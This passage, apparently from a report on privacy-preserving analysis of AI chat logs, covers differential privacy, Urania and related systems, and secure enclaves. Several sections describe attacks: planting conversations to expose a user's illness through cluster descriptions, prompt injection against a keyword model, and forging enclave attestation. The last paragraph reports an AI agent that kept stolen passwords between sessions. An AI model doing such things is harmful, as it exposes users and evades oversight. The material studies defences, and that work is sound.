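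Annamalai and colleagues note that who can carry out the attack depends on who can read the results. An outside attacker needed a curious employee to read the descriptions while Anthropic kept them private, but can read them directly once they are public. The attacker can also plant extra conversations to make up for sampling. Most attempts will fail, but the attacker can make no guess when nothing matches and trust the few answers that remain.

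A rough calculation suggests that sampling makes this attack much harder. Suppose a study samples 1% of conversations. The attacker must then plant about 4,900 conversations to have an even chance of getting at least 49 into the sample. If the teacher mentioned her illness in one conversation, there is a 1% chance that it is sampled. If the rest of the attack then works for 2% of targets, as it did among 100,000 chats, these chances multiply to about one success in 10,000 attempts. The attacker would need to plant about 49 million conversations per success, too many for a neighbour to write.

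The attack is more likely to succeed against someone who writes about her illness every day. If she has 100 such conversations, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one, and the attacker needs to plant fewer than 800,000 conversations per success. Well-funded attackers have operated on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models. They had a strong commercial motive, and Anthropic caught them. Few people's diagnoses would probably justify a similar effort, though a politician's might.

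These figures depend on the assumed sampling rate and on a copy that differs from the real system in several ways. Nobody has tested whether the attack would get past Anthropic's human review. The planted instructions are also written for one question, about what the user requested, whereas outside researchers write their own questions. The copy drops a group of 49, whereas Anthropic tells researchers that it merges some clusters that are too small. A merged cluster could include other patients, so the attacker could no longer be sure whose disease he was reading about. But the team may not have found the best attack, and someone who knew more about the target would do better.

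The describing model reads only 50 answers from each cluster, which is another obstacle for an attacker who does not know the exact minimum. If 1,000 planted conversations end up in the target's cluster, the model has a 5% chance of reading her answer. Annamalai and colleagues found that, among 100,000 chats with Claude models, 1,000 planted conversations landed in the same cluster as the target for 9% of targets, so about 1 target in 200 would be exposed.

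The two sides differ partly because Anthropic asks whether an attack is likely, while the team asks whether the design prevents it. Data protection law focuses more on likelihood. The ICO tells publishers to disregard purely theoretical risks, and the EDPB considers only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use. Both also want publishers to reassess the risk as techniques improve, and the ICO asks for a "very robust approach" to public releases because the publisher cannot take them back.

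Desfontaines thinks Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because of the sampling and because, as he understood it, Anthropic was not sharing the output publicly. He objects that the 2024 paper relied on neither point and presented the design as private in itself. The second point no longer holds for the three published studies, whose output is public. Anthropic answers part of his objection in the new threat model, where it specifies which attackers it has in mind and explains why it dismisses the others.

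The higher minimums that Anthropic plans would also make planting harder, although it proposed them for another reason. If a cluster needed 500 conversations from different users, the attacker would have to get 499 into the sample, and if the model were still given 50 answers, there would be only a 10% chance that the target's was among them. But the cluster of 140 conversations about diet during medical treatment would no longer appear separately, so an analyst could not notice a problem there.

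## Differential privacy for counts and summaries

The attack with planted conversations works because a minimum group size is a fixed threshold. Adding the music teacher's one conversation brings the planted group from 49 to the minimum of 50, which raises the chance of a release from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the system instead adds a random number to each group's size before comparing it with 50. With a suitable kind of randomness, the planted group appears 18% of the time without her conversation and 50% of the time with it. Seeing the group then gives the neighbour only a hint, because it could easily have appeared anyway. (A description that named her disease would still expose her, so the words need similar treatment.)

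Differential privacy turns this idea into a requirement on the whole analysis. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim proved that too many accurate answers about a database expose its contents.

### What ε and δ limit

Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one has a single extra record. An analysis M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

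Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

E could be "the group appears" or "the table shows at least three cases". The inequality must hold whichever dataset has the extra record, so adding or removing the teacher's conversation can't change the chance of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from δ. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, enough to raise an 18% chance to about 50%. The δ term allows for rare failures of the limit and is often around one in a million.

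The same limit applies to what a reader can learn. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that the teacher's conversation is in the data. Leaving δ aside, the release can raise his estimate only so far:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |
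| 17 | 24 million times | practically 100% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attacker may fall far short of them. They hold regardless of what the attacker already knows or who wrote the other conversations, so an attacker cannot exceed them by planting 49 or even 49,000 conversations.

Like the Census Bureau's reconstruction experiment, the definition leaves out inferences that an attacker could have made without the person's own data.

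### Noise for the 500 and for the 3

The standard way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which gives a density of (1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b) at a distance z from the true count. The scale b equals Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the count. If Δ is 1, the teacher's conversation shifts the whole curve by at most 1, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

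The standard deviation of this noise is √2 · b. In the running example, 250,000 conversations contain 500 endorsed false beliefs, 3 of them in one cell. If each user counts at most once and ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the noise is within 3 of zero 95% of the time. The published total might be 498 or 502. The cell of 3 might be published as anything from 0 to 6, but chance in the original sample already made that cell almost as uncertain.

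The definition doesn't specify what a "record" is, and a user can have many conversations. If the privacy unit is a single conversation, a person with 20 conversations gets a much weaker guarantee, because the ε for all of them together can be 20 times as large. To give each person ε = 1, the provider has to cap everyone's contribution, say at 20 conversations, and set Δ to 20, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 28.

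This much noise is still tolerable for the total. It is usually within 60 of zero, so the published rate would usually be between 0.18% and 0.22%, about the same margin as the sampling error. The cell of 3 becomes useless, with a 43% chance of coming out negative. The noise adds more error than sampling does for any count below about 800.

A lower cap reduces the noise but discards more of what heavy users write. If people with serious illnesses talk to the assistant every day, a cap of one conversation each would make their problems look rarer than they are.

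### Adding up the cost of several releases

Privacy costs add up, a rule known as composition. Two releases from the same records with budgets of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined cost of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This handles the earlier case of the husband who subtracted April's table from March's. If both tables have fresh noise at ε = 1, the difference between two cells has a standard deviation of 2, which hides a change of one conversation. But twelve monthly tables from the same records would cost 12 in total, and an attacker could average away much of the noise. To stay within 1 for the year, the provider would need a standard deviation of about 17 in every table, even with each user counted once. (More careful accounting can give a smaller total when there are many releases.)

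Each conversation falls into only one combination of language and region, so the provider can publish all nine cells of a table, with noise added to each, for no more privacy loss than publishing one. Similarly, if each month's table covers only that month's conversations, publishing more tables does not increase the privacy loss for any one conversation. It does increase the privacy loss for people who come back in later months, because their conversations are counted in several tables.

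Anything computed from a protected result without going back to the records keeps the same privacy guarantee. This rule, called post-processing, lets a provider round the noisy counts, chart them or have a language model describe them. The rule does not guarantee accuracy. Changing negative counts to zero, for example, raises small counts on average. With the larger noise above, an empty cell would show an average of 10 conversations after this correction.

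### Words nobody listed in advance

Adding noise to counts is not enough when the categories themselves come from the data. Suppose a provider publishes a noisy count for every word that users typed. If "requiem" is on the list, someone typed it, however inaccurate its count. If only one user typed it, the word could not have appeared without that user's conversation. Pure differential privacy lets one person's data multiply the probability of an output by at most a fixed factor, but here the data raises that probability from zero, which no factor can do.

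The solution is to add noise to each word's count and release only the words that pass a threshold, set so high that a word from a single conversation almost never gets through. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the threshold

τ = (k/ε) · ln[(e^(ε/k) + 2δ/k − 1) / ((e^(ε/k) + 1) · δ/k)],

rounded up, where *k* is the most words that one record can supply. For ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, a word needs a noisy count above 14 if each conversation supplies one word, and above 66 if it supplies five. If the guarantee covers people who can each supply 100 different words over 20 conversations, the threshold is 1,313 users. A new kind of failure that affects a few hundred people would almost certainly stay hidden.

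If a provider lists the categories beforehand, it doesn't need the threshold. For a fixed yes-or-no question, such as the one about false beliefs, it can publish the noisy count however small it is.

### How the 2020 census set its budget

The mathematics does not determine how large ε should be. For its 2020 count, the US Census Bureau replaced record swapping with differential privacy and left the choice of ε to a committee of senior officials. The Bureau ran the 2010 census data through the new system at several settings, published the results and asked data users to compare them with the original tables. For the data used to draw voting districts, it aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within 5 percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time in areas with at least 500 people.

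Complaints about accuracy led to a larger budget. Test files from 2020 used a total ε of 4.5, and one from April 2021 used 12.2. In June 2021 the committee settled on 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and the rest for data about housing. More detailed tables published later used additional budget.

By itself, an ε of 17.14 guarantees almost no privacy. Yet in the Census Bureau's reconstruction experiment, the attacker did hardly better than guessing against data with the 2020 noise. Both can be true because ε limits what any possible attack could learn, and the experiment tested only one attack. The Bureau had also divided the privacy budget among many statistics, so each block figure had much more noise than one would expect from the total ε.

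The system added noise at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the figures so that counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones and none was negative. State populations stayed exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

The noise distorted counts for small places most, because an error that is negligible for a city can be a large share of a village's population. The ban on negative counts also tended to raise very small populations, and since the state total was fixed, counts elsewhere had to fall. Tribal representatives objected that early test files shifted population away from reservations, and the Bureau rearranged its geographic units to reduce such errors. Some published blocks had children but no adults, or occupied homes but no residents. Alabama sued to stop the system, but in June 2021 a federal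 court refused to block it.

The Bureau advised users to combine blocks, since much of the noise then cancels out. It could also point out that swapping had distorted earlier censuses by an amount it kept secret, while the amount of noise it used in 2020 was public. Neither argument helps a mayor who needs the population of one village. The case for accuracy prevailed with the 2026 ban on noise.

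A language with few users has much the same problem as a village. The provider adds the same noise to its count as to the count for English, so the noise may hide a failure specific to that language. Replacing negative counts with zero would also bias a table of empty or nearly empty cells upward, and could suggest a problem in languages where the assistant had made no mistakes. Publishing the negative numbers looks odd but avoids this bias. Like the Bureau, a provider could test several privacy budgets on old data and publish the error for each language before choosing a budget.

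### Summaries written from keywords

Clio puts no such limit on what one conversation can contribute to its descriptions. Liu and colleagues at Google solved this with Urania, which doesn't give any conversations to the model that writes the descriptions.

Urania begins like Clio, with a short summary and an embedding of each conversation. A differentially private version of k-means then finds the cluster centres. It outputs only the centres, because a list of which conversation belongs to which cluster would reveal individual records.

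Urania next assigns each conversation to the nearest centre internally and adds noise to the cluster sizes. It skips clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A model then writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

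The teacher's conversation might contribute "health", "diet" and "email" if those words are on the list, but not "requiem" or the name of her town, which aren't on it. Some of the lists in the experiments came from public chats, and others came from the private conversations, using a noisy threshold like the one above.

Urania's guarantee doesn't depend on the models following their instructions. If an attacker uses prompt injection to take over the model that picks keywords, ordinary code still limits each conversation to five words from the list, and the noise is large enough to cover any five. The writing model sees only the noisy keywords, so its output is post-processing and can't weaken the guarantee, even if the model ignores every privacy instruction. Changing the models doesn't change Urania's ε, whereas Clio needs new tests after each change because models may differ in how well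 they remove private details.

The guarantee is one of output privacy only, since the models still read the raw conversations on Google's computers.

### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection and compared its topics with those of a simplified version of Clio. They name their settings by the budgets for clustering and keywords. Noisy cluster sizes cost another 1 and the private keyword list another 1, which gives these totals:

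| Setting | Clustering + keywords + sizes + list | Total ε | Topic coverage | Clusters | Model judges preferring Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 | 17 | 0.723 | about 3,700 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 | 14 | 0.461 | about 3,300 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 8 | 0.271 | not given | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 | 0.078 | about 300 | 64% |

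Without noise, Urania covered 90.7% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the noise rather than the keyword method. The setting called "high privacy" finds less than a tenth of the topics and still allows odds to change by up to a factor of 148.

Private clustering causes much of the damage. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm finds fewer usable centres and puts many of them far from any real conversations, so some are assigned none. Between the first two settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that some kinds of conversation disappear as a group, but they could not tell from their tests which ones, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

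Coverage also depends on how the keywords are chosen. At the "low privacy" setting, it rose from 0.461 to 0.589 when a language model, rather than a statistical formula based on word frequency, proposed them.

Surprisingly, a model that compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations preferred Urania's at every setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that fixed keywords can produce more concise and focused descriptions. But the model was mostly choosing between two poor summaries, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored their summaries separately.

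Individual examples make the preference look even less reassuring. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The word "Russian" was probably not on the keyword list, and a system that can't mention a language is of little use for studying small language groups. Liu and colleagues expect human judges to notice such losses of detail more often, but they did not test this.

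### The planted attack on Urania

Liu and colleagues tested for leaks by mixing one sensitive conversation with up to 99 harmless ones and trying to tell from the summaries whether it was there. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Because the attack barely worked even on the unprotected Clio, its low score against Urania is weak evidence of Urania's privacy.

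The attack with planted conversations is a better test. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on Urania, using the list of possible diseases as the keyword list to make the system as vulnerable as possible. The table gives the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct.

| Models running the system | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Copy of Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |
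| Llama 3 | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 | 51% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 25, noise often makes the description name a disease that nobody in the cluster has. The attacker sees "lymphoma" in both the true and the false cases and can't tell them apart, which removes the main strength of the attack on Clio. At ε = 50 this protection is weaker, and with Qwen models it disappears.

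Even ε = 25 allows odds to change by a factor of 72 billion, so the formal limit does not explain why the attack failed so often. As with the census, the noise gave more protection against one attack than the guarantee ensures against all attacks. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values of ε mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor, and warn that these values would probably be inadequate in practice. They also assumed that each person had a single conversation. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so someone who asks about her illness every week would have less protection.

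### Urania on real Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania on its own users' data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied how people create and edit images with Gemini. The sample had 2.1 million conversations from early 2026, which Urania sorted into about 800 clusters. A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked for an image to be remade from scratch. The total ε for everything published is at most 0.04, with δ = 0.

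That is less than a hundredth of the budget at which Urania lost nearly all its topics in the 2025 tests. Part of the explanation is random sampling. If each conversation has a probability *q* of entering the sample, an analysis with budget ε has an effective budget of

ln(1 + q · (e^ε − 1)).

When *q* is 1%, a budget of 1 becomes 0.017. This smaller budget applies only if nobody knows which conversations are in the sample. For someone known to be in it, the original ε applies. A very large sample also improves accuracy, because the noise stays the same size as the clusters grow.

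The results are detailed enough to be interesting. People appear in nearly 80% of the requests for social and viral images, and users in that category repeated a full request about twice as often as they made a small correction. Other clusters cover cake photography, organic chemistry diagrams and portraits of people after sudden hair loss.

Researchers interested in how a model behaves would learn less from this study, because Tucker-Ray and colleagues measured only what users asked for, not the images Gemini produced. Repeated requests may indicate dissatisfaction, but users can repeat themselves for other reasons. Nobody could check the model's labels against the original conversations, so the team treats the percentages as rough indications. The privacy unit is again one conversation, and researchers can't tell from the data whether someone came back the next day with the same problem.

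Small groups are mostly missing from the results. As an extra precaution, the team removed clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. It ranked a country on a feature only if more than 100 of that country's conversations had the feature. Humour and meme formats did not show up in the results for marketing images. They may be absent or too rare to measure.

### Replacing the private clusters

Three systems from autumn 2026 are designed to avoid Urania's weakest step. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the embeddings and the clustering. A model writes a summary and five keywords for each text, and a noisy threshold removes the rare keywords. Another model proposes topics from the remaining keywords, and the system assigns each summary to the topic that fits it best. It then repeats the process within each topic, and each level adds to the total ε.

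With a tight privacy budget, private clustering divides the data almost at random. Calliope instead loses its more specific keywords, so its topics get broader but still make sense. In tests at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, Calliope's descriptions made it easier to tell which texts belonged to which topic than Urania's did, although Urania had twice the stated privacy budget. The tests used short public texts, such as banking questions and film reviews, rather than chat logs. On the largest collection, Calliope cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

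If no keyword passes the threshold, Calliope's model makes up topics from general knowledge. These topics may look sensible even though they aren't based on the data, so readers would need to check the noisy counts to see whether a topic had any conversations in it.

Urania's output also can't answer many of the questions researchers have. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) start from a list of questions, work out which attributes would answer them and sort every conversation by those attributes. They then release an artificial table with roughly the same combinations of attributes as the real one. On WildChat at ε = 1, a model using only this table answered 63% of test questions correctly, compared with 6% for a model using Urania's output.

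Raising ε to 10 improved Urania's score only to 7%, so noise did not cause the low score. Titles and keywords don't record, for example, which kinds of request led to which kinds of reply. The comparison probably favors SHIP, which was designed for this task. Chen and colleagues note that SHIP and the answer key both use three levels of categories, which may give SHIP a further advantage.

SHIP can also recover some rare categories. When the noisy threshold removes a category, a model can propose it again from general knowledge, and the system then counts it like any other. This helps with behaviours that a model is likely to propose, but it would not have helped with calculator hacking before anyone had seen it. SHIP did badly on long sequences of topics within a conversation, because almost every long sequence is unique.

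### Protecting everything one person wrote

Calliope and SHIP, as tested, protect one record at a time. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) extends the guarantee to everything a person has contributed. Its system, DP-SPIN, uses a list of concepts fixed without looking at the private data. Each text gets a total weight of at most 1, spread over a few of these concepts. The system adds up each person's weights and, if the sum is above a cap *B*, scales them down so that they sum to *B*.

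With *B* = 1, someone with 20 conversations about her illness affects the results no more than someone with one, so the noise does not have to grow with the number of conversations. However, the output then describes what the average person talks about rather than what the average conversation is about. Both figures are useful for studying false beliefs about illness, but a provider that wants to know how often its assistant makes the mistake needs the per-conversation figure.

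DP-SPIN releases the ten concepts with the highest noisy totals, and a model writes a summary from them. A separate program then checks every number and comparison in the summary against the released figures. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews, two of the three versions kept nearly all the weight of the true top ten, even when they protected whole users. Razeghi did not test the system on chats.

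He also added artificial texts about one extra concept to see how common it had to be before it appeared in the top ten. When there were few such texts, the concept seldom appeared, even though it was on the list of candidates from the start. A top ten excludes rare concepts even without noise, so a provider studying rare behaviour would do better to publish the noisy count for every concept on a short list.

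Even then, small languages need more data. At ε = 1 and with up to 20 conversations per user, the noise is usually less than 10% of the true count only when there are at least 600 cases. If a behaviour occurs in 0.2% of conversations, finding that many cases takes 300,000 conversations in one language, more than the whole sample in the running example. The provider could reduce the relative noise by sampling a larger share of the conversations in small languages, or all of them, but users of those languages would then lose the protection of possibly not being in the sample.

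## Secure enclaves and storage the provider does not control

Urania protects the published results, but users still have to trust that no employee or hacker reads the raw conversations on Google's computers. Secure enclaves are meant to reduce the need for that trust.

### What attestation proves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates. Software outside it, including the operating system, cannot read or change the program inside. The processor also encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips, so anyone who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. On servers, an enclave usually holds a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so ordinary programs can run in it with few changes. The main versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

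Attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is in the enclave. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the basic form. The person checking sends a random number. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs both with a secret key protected by the chip:

σ = Sign(secret key; Hash(program), random number).

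The checker verifies the signature using the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. The random number shows that the signature is not a copy of an old one.

A valid signature proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An enclave could run a program that prints every conversation in full, and its attestation would still be valid. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the hash in the attestation.

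An enclave by itself provides only input privacy. Running Clio in one would not stop the attack with planted conversations, because the attacker needs only the released descriptions. Duddu and He point out that a model in an enclave can also repeat sensitive inputs in its answers.

### Google's system for phone recordings

Google uses a system that combines enclaves with differential privacy. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. The system analyses transcripts from Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones that records speech and uses AI to transcribe and summarise it. The developers wanted to know what people use the app for, such as reminders or business meetings.

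Suppose the music teacher records a reminder to ask her oncologist about fasting, and her phone selects the transcript for analysis. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which runs in its own enclave. The phone then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the exact programs that may process the transcript and the privacy settings they must use. Google can keep the upload in ordinary storage because only the approved programs can open it.

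When a program requests the decryption key, the key service checks the program's attestation against the policy and refuses any program that isn't listed. The phone therefore has to check only the key service, and it can go offline after the upload.

The policy also fixes ε and δ and limits how many results can use the same upload. Without that limit, Google could repeat the analysis and average away the noise. The key service stores its record of past uses together with the keys, so anyone who wiped the record to reset the limit would also destroy the keys.

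Keys expire after a set time, which makes old uploads unreadable. But the key service has no trustworthy clock of its own, so it relies on the time from Google's servers. If that time were badly wrong, it would mostly hurt Google, since phones would reject the keys. Still, outsiders can't verify that data expires on schedule.

In another enclave, Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model with about 4 billion parameters, reads the transcript and answers a question about it, such as what its topic is. The software resets the model after every upload, so an instruction planted in someone else's transcript could not affect the teacher's label. Another step counts the labels, adds noise to the counts and withholds labels that are too rare. Only the noisy counts leave the enclaves. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives an example in which "reminder" and "business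 meeting" are released but "alien encounter" is withheld.

The amount of noise added can itself leak information about an upload. It depends on how many labels one upload may contribute, and if the analyst doesn't know a sensible cap, the system uses the 83rd percentile of labels per upload. Cheu and colleagues explain how an attacker could exploit an exact calculation of this cap. Suppose he wants to know whether the teacher's upload has only the label "reminder" or also "cancer". He mixes it with 82 fake uploads that have one label and 17 that have two. The cap is then 1 if her upload has one label and 2 if it has two. Google's system therefore also uses a differentially private method to choose the cap, and runs it on a separate random share of the uploads so that no upload loses privacy in both steps.

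### What an outsider can check

A phone uploads data only if a public transparency log lists both the key service's software and the access policy. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) identifies the log as Rekor, which is designed so that nobody can change past entries without being detected. Because everyone sees the same log, Google can't show researchers a strict policy while secretly giving a user's phone a lax one.

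Google has also published the source code. An outsider can build the programs, compare their hashes with the log, and confirm which programs can open the uploads and how much noise they must add. However, the phone doesn't check whether a policy is harmful. If Google published a harmful one, the log would let outsiders detect it, but phones could follow it until someone did.

The log doesn't show what Google is asking, because the access policy leaves out the model's instructions. Google's analysts can therefore change the question without publishing a new policy. Lagzdin and Ramage argue that this is safe because the noise protects each person even if the question is designed to single someone out. That is a good argument about disclosure, but a user who objects to Google counting recordings about cancer still can't find out whether it does.

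Recorder's analysis covers some of the transcripts from people who turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, so it has the usual bias of volunteer data. The published chart of topics used ε = 1. Lagzdin and Ramage describe this as protection for each user, whereas Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both descriptions can be true only if each person contributes one upload to an analysis, which Google's teams have to arrange through the upload schedule. Google plans to group uploads by person inside the enclave, which would remove the dependence on the schedule.

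Google gives no figure for how often Gemma chooses the right topic. Cheu and colleagues state an accuracy target only for the cap on labels, which should have a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles. Checking the labels on real transcripts would be difficult because the system is designed to stop people from reading them. Google could test the model on recordings from consenting volunteers, but these might be easier to classify than real transcripts.

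The design could also help researchers study how models behave. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest putting a second model in the enclave to grade Recorder's summaries. A provider could use a similar grader to check whether its assistant had endorsed a false belief about an illness. But recordings start on the user's phone, while a chatbot conversation normally has to reach the provider's servers to get a reply. Analyzing chats in an enclave adds little protection if the provider also keeps a readable copy. The assistant would have to run in an enclave as well, as some of Apple's and Meta's AI features do.

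### Attacks on current chips

Cheu and colleagues admit that their system doesn't yet prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, the length of encrypted data or patterns of memory use. They also assume that the chip maker does not collude with Google.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, used a side channel to read prompts sent to language models running in Intel enclaves. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table and replaces it with a number. The computer's operator can't read the encrypted table, but can detect which parts of it the tokenizer uses by temporarily blocking access to pages of memory and measuring how quickly the processor responds to requests for particular addresses. Since the tokenizer is public, an attacker can work out the words from these locations.

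The prompts that the attack recovered from a single run were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, the model family that Google uses for Recorder. The attacker doesn't need physical access but must control the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine's virtual computers. Protecting the graphics processor (GPU) doesn't help, because the tokenizer typically runs on the main processor.

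Hornetz and colleagues also built a tokenizer that uses memory in the same pattern whatever the text, which closes this leak at an acceptable cost in speed. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice, agrees that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack. Google runs the Recorder analysis on AMD chips, and the team tested only Intel's. That is limited comfort, since AMD's *TDXRay* classifies such techniques as known behaviour that SEV-SNP does not promise to prevent. Google also plans to use Intel's TDX for larger models. (One of the researchers behind the attack, Albert Cheu, is a lead author of the paper on Google's system.)

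Other attacks break attestation itself. AMD's chips derive their signing keys from a secret seed by hashing it repeatedly. Older firmware (the chip's built-in software) receives a value further along the chain. Because nobody can reverse a hash, a hacker who breaks old firmware shouldn't be able to sign reports as newer firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw and ran their own code on the chip's security processor. They found that AMD had protected the seed against reading but had left related settings open to changes.

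An attacker who has the seed can forge a report for any firmware version, so updating the firmware doesn't restore trust. A dishonest operator could run a program that copies every transcript and present a forged report for the approved program. The attack requires full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware. Cheu and colleagues don't specify which generation of AMD chips Google uses.

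An attacker with physical access to the machine has a cheaper option. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so repeated patterns reveal information. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to pass off unprotected programs as protected ones. They also obtained signing keys from programs in enclaves on recent AMD chips. Intel says it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

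Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope because they expect the data centre's operator to keep intruders out. This assumption suits a bank renting a cloud server from a company it trusts, but it suits Recorder less well, because Google owns the servers and isn't supposed to see the transcripts.

The enclave still helps protect the teacher's recording. An employee with database access, who might otherwise look it up in a few seconds, would have to take over the server's software or tamper with the hardware, probably without colleagues noticing. The protection is much stronger against a curious employee or a thief with a copy of the stored data than against Google as a company.

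Researchers also keep finding flaws in enclave designs. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX, it found one flaw that let an operator take over an enclave completely and four that could leak confidential memory from the software that manages enclaves.

### The cost in speed

Running a language model in an enclave is only slightly slower than running it on an ordinary server. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025) measured the difference with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors, and also tested an Nvidia H100 GPU.

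| Hardware | Loss from using an enclave |
|---|---|
| One Intel processor | Under 10% of throughput, up to 20% more delay per word |
| Two linked Intel processors | 12–24% |
| Nvidia H100 GPU | 4–8% of throughput |

The loss is larger with two processors partly because the machine must encrypt all data passing between them. On the GPU, the loss shrinks with larger batches and longer texts, which suits the analysis of stored conversations. If the price rises in proportion to computing time, an 8% loss would raise the cost of asking one question about 250,000 conversations from about $110 to $120.

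Google is limited to a small model because the Recorder analysis runs only on ordinary processors, which are much slower than GPUs for this work, and not because of the enclave itself. According to Tandon, the analysis was still using the 4-billion-parameter Gemma in 2026, with batches of around 100,000 inputs, and speed and memory made it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google plans to add Nvidia GPUs and its own AI chips. Larger models would probably label transcripts more accurately, and they would also make the kind of private clustering Urania uses practical inside the enclave.

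### Splitting or blurring the data instead

Secure multi-party computation replaces trust in a chip with trust that several parties won't collude. In a simple version, the teacher's phone has to report a 1, which means the assistant endorsed a false belief. The phone picks a random number, say 734, and sends it to one organisation and −733 to another. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives from all phones. Neither total reveals anything alone, but adding the two gives the true count.

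This works well for sums but badly for language models, which need billions of multiplications for each word. According to Duddu and He, running a language model under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, producing a one-token answer about each of 250,000 conversations would take 19 months of continuous computing. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a single computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing, according to Chrapek and colleagues.

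The practical solution is to have a model on the phone choose the label and use cryptography only to add up the labels. But small models make more mistakes, and running them can slow the phone down. The system still has to add noise, since an attacker who controls all the other phones can subtract their labels from the total to find the remaining phone's label.

Google's earlier protocols for secure addition required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes one that needs a single message from each contributing phone. Small committees of phones hold information that can unlock the noisy total but not any individual answer. Google's engineers expect researchers to keep finding side channels in enclaves, so Google runs this protocol inside them to keep a broken enclave from exposing anyone's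 data. The first planned use is to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content. The protocol would not protect the Recorder analysis in its current form, because the model has to read the transcript on the server.

A phone can also add noise to its own answer before sending it, so its user doesn't have to trust any server. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, each phone would give the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. Analysts can correct for the false answers on average, but the randomness from all the phones adds up. Suppose 250,000 people each report on one conversation, and the true answer is yes for 500 of them. The estimate would have a standard deviation of about 480, so it could easily be below zero or above 1,000. If an enclave instead added noise once, after counting, the standard deviation would be about 1.4.

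### Business data under the customer's keys

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an AI provider keep their conversations. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes each exchange after answering. Safety checks could then examine only one request at a time, but each request in an attack spread over many requests can look harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes such an attack on roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

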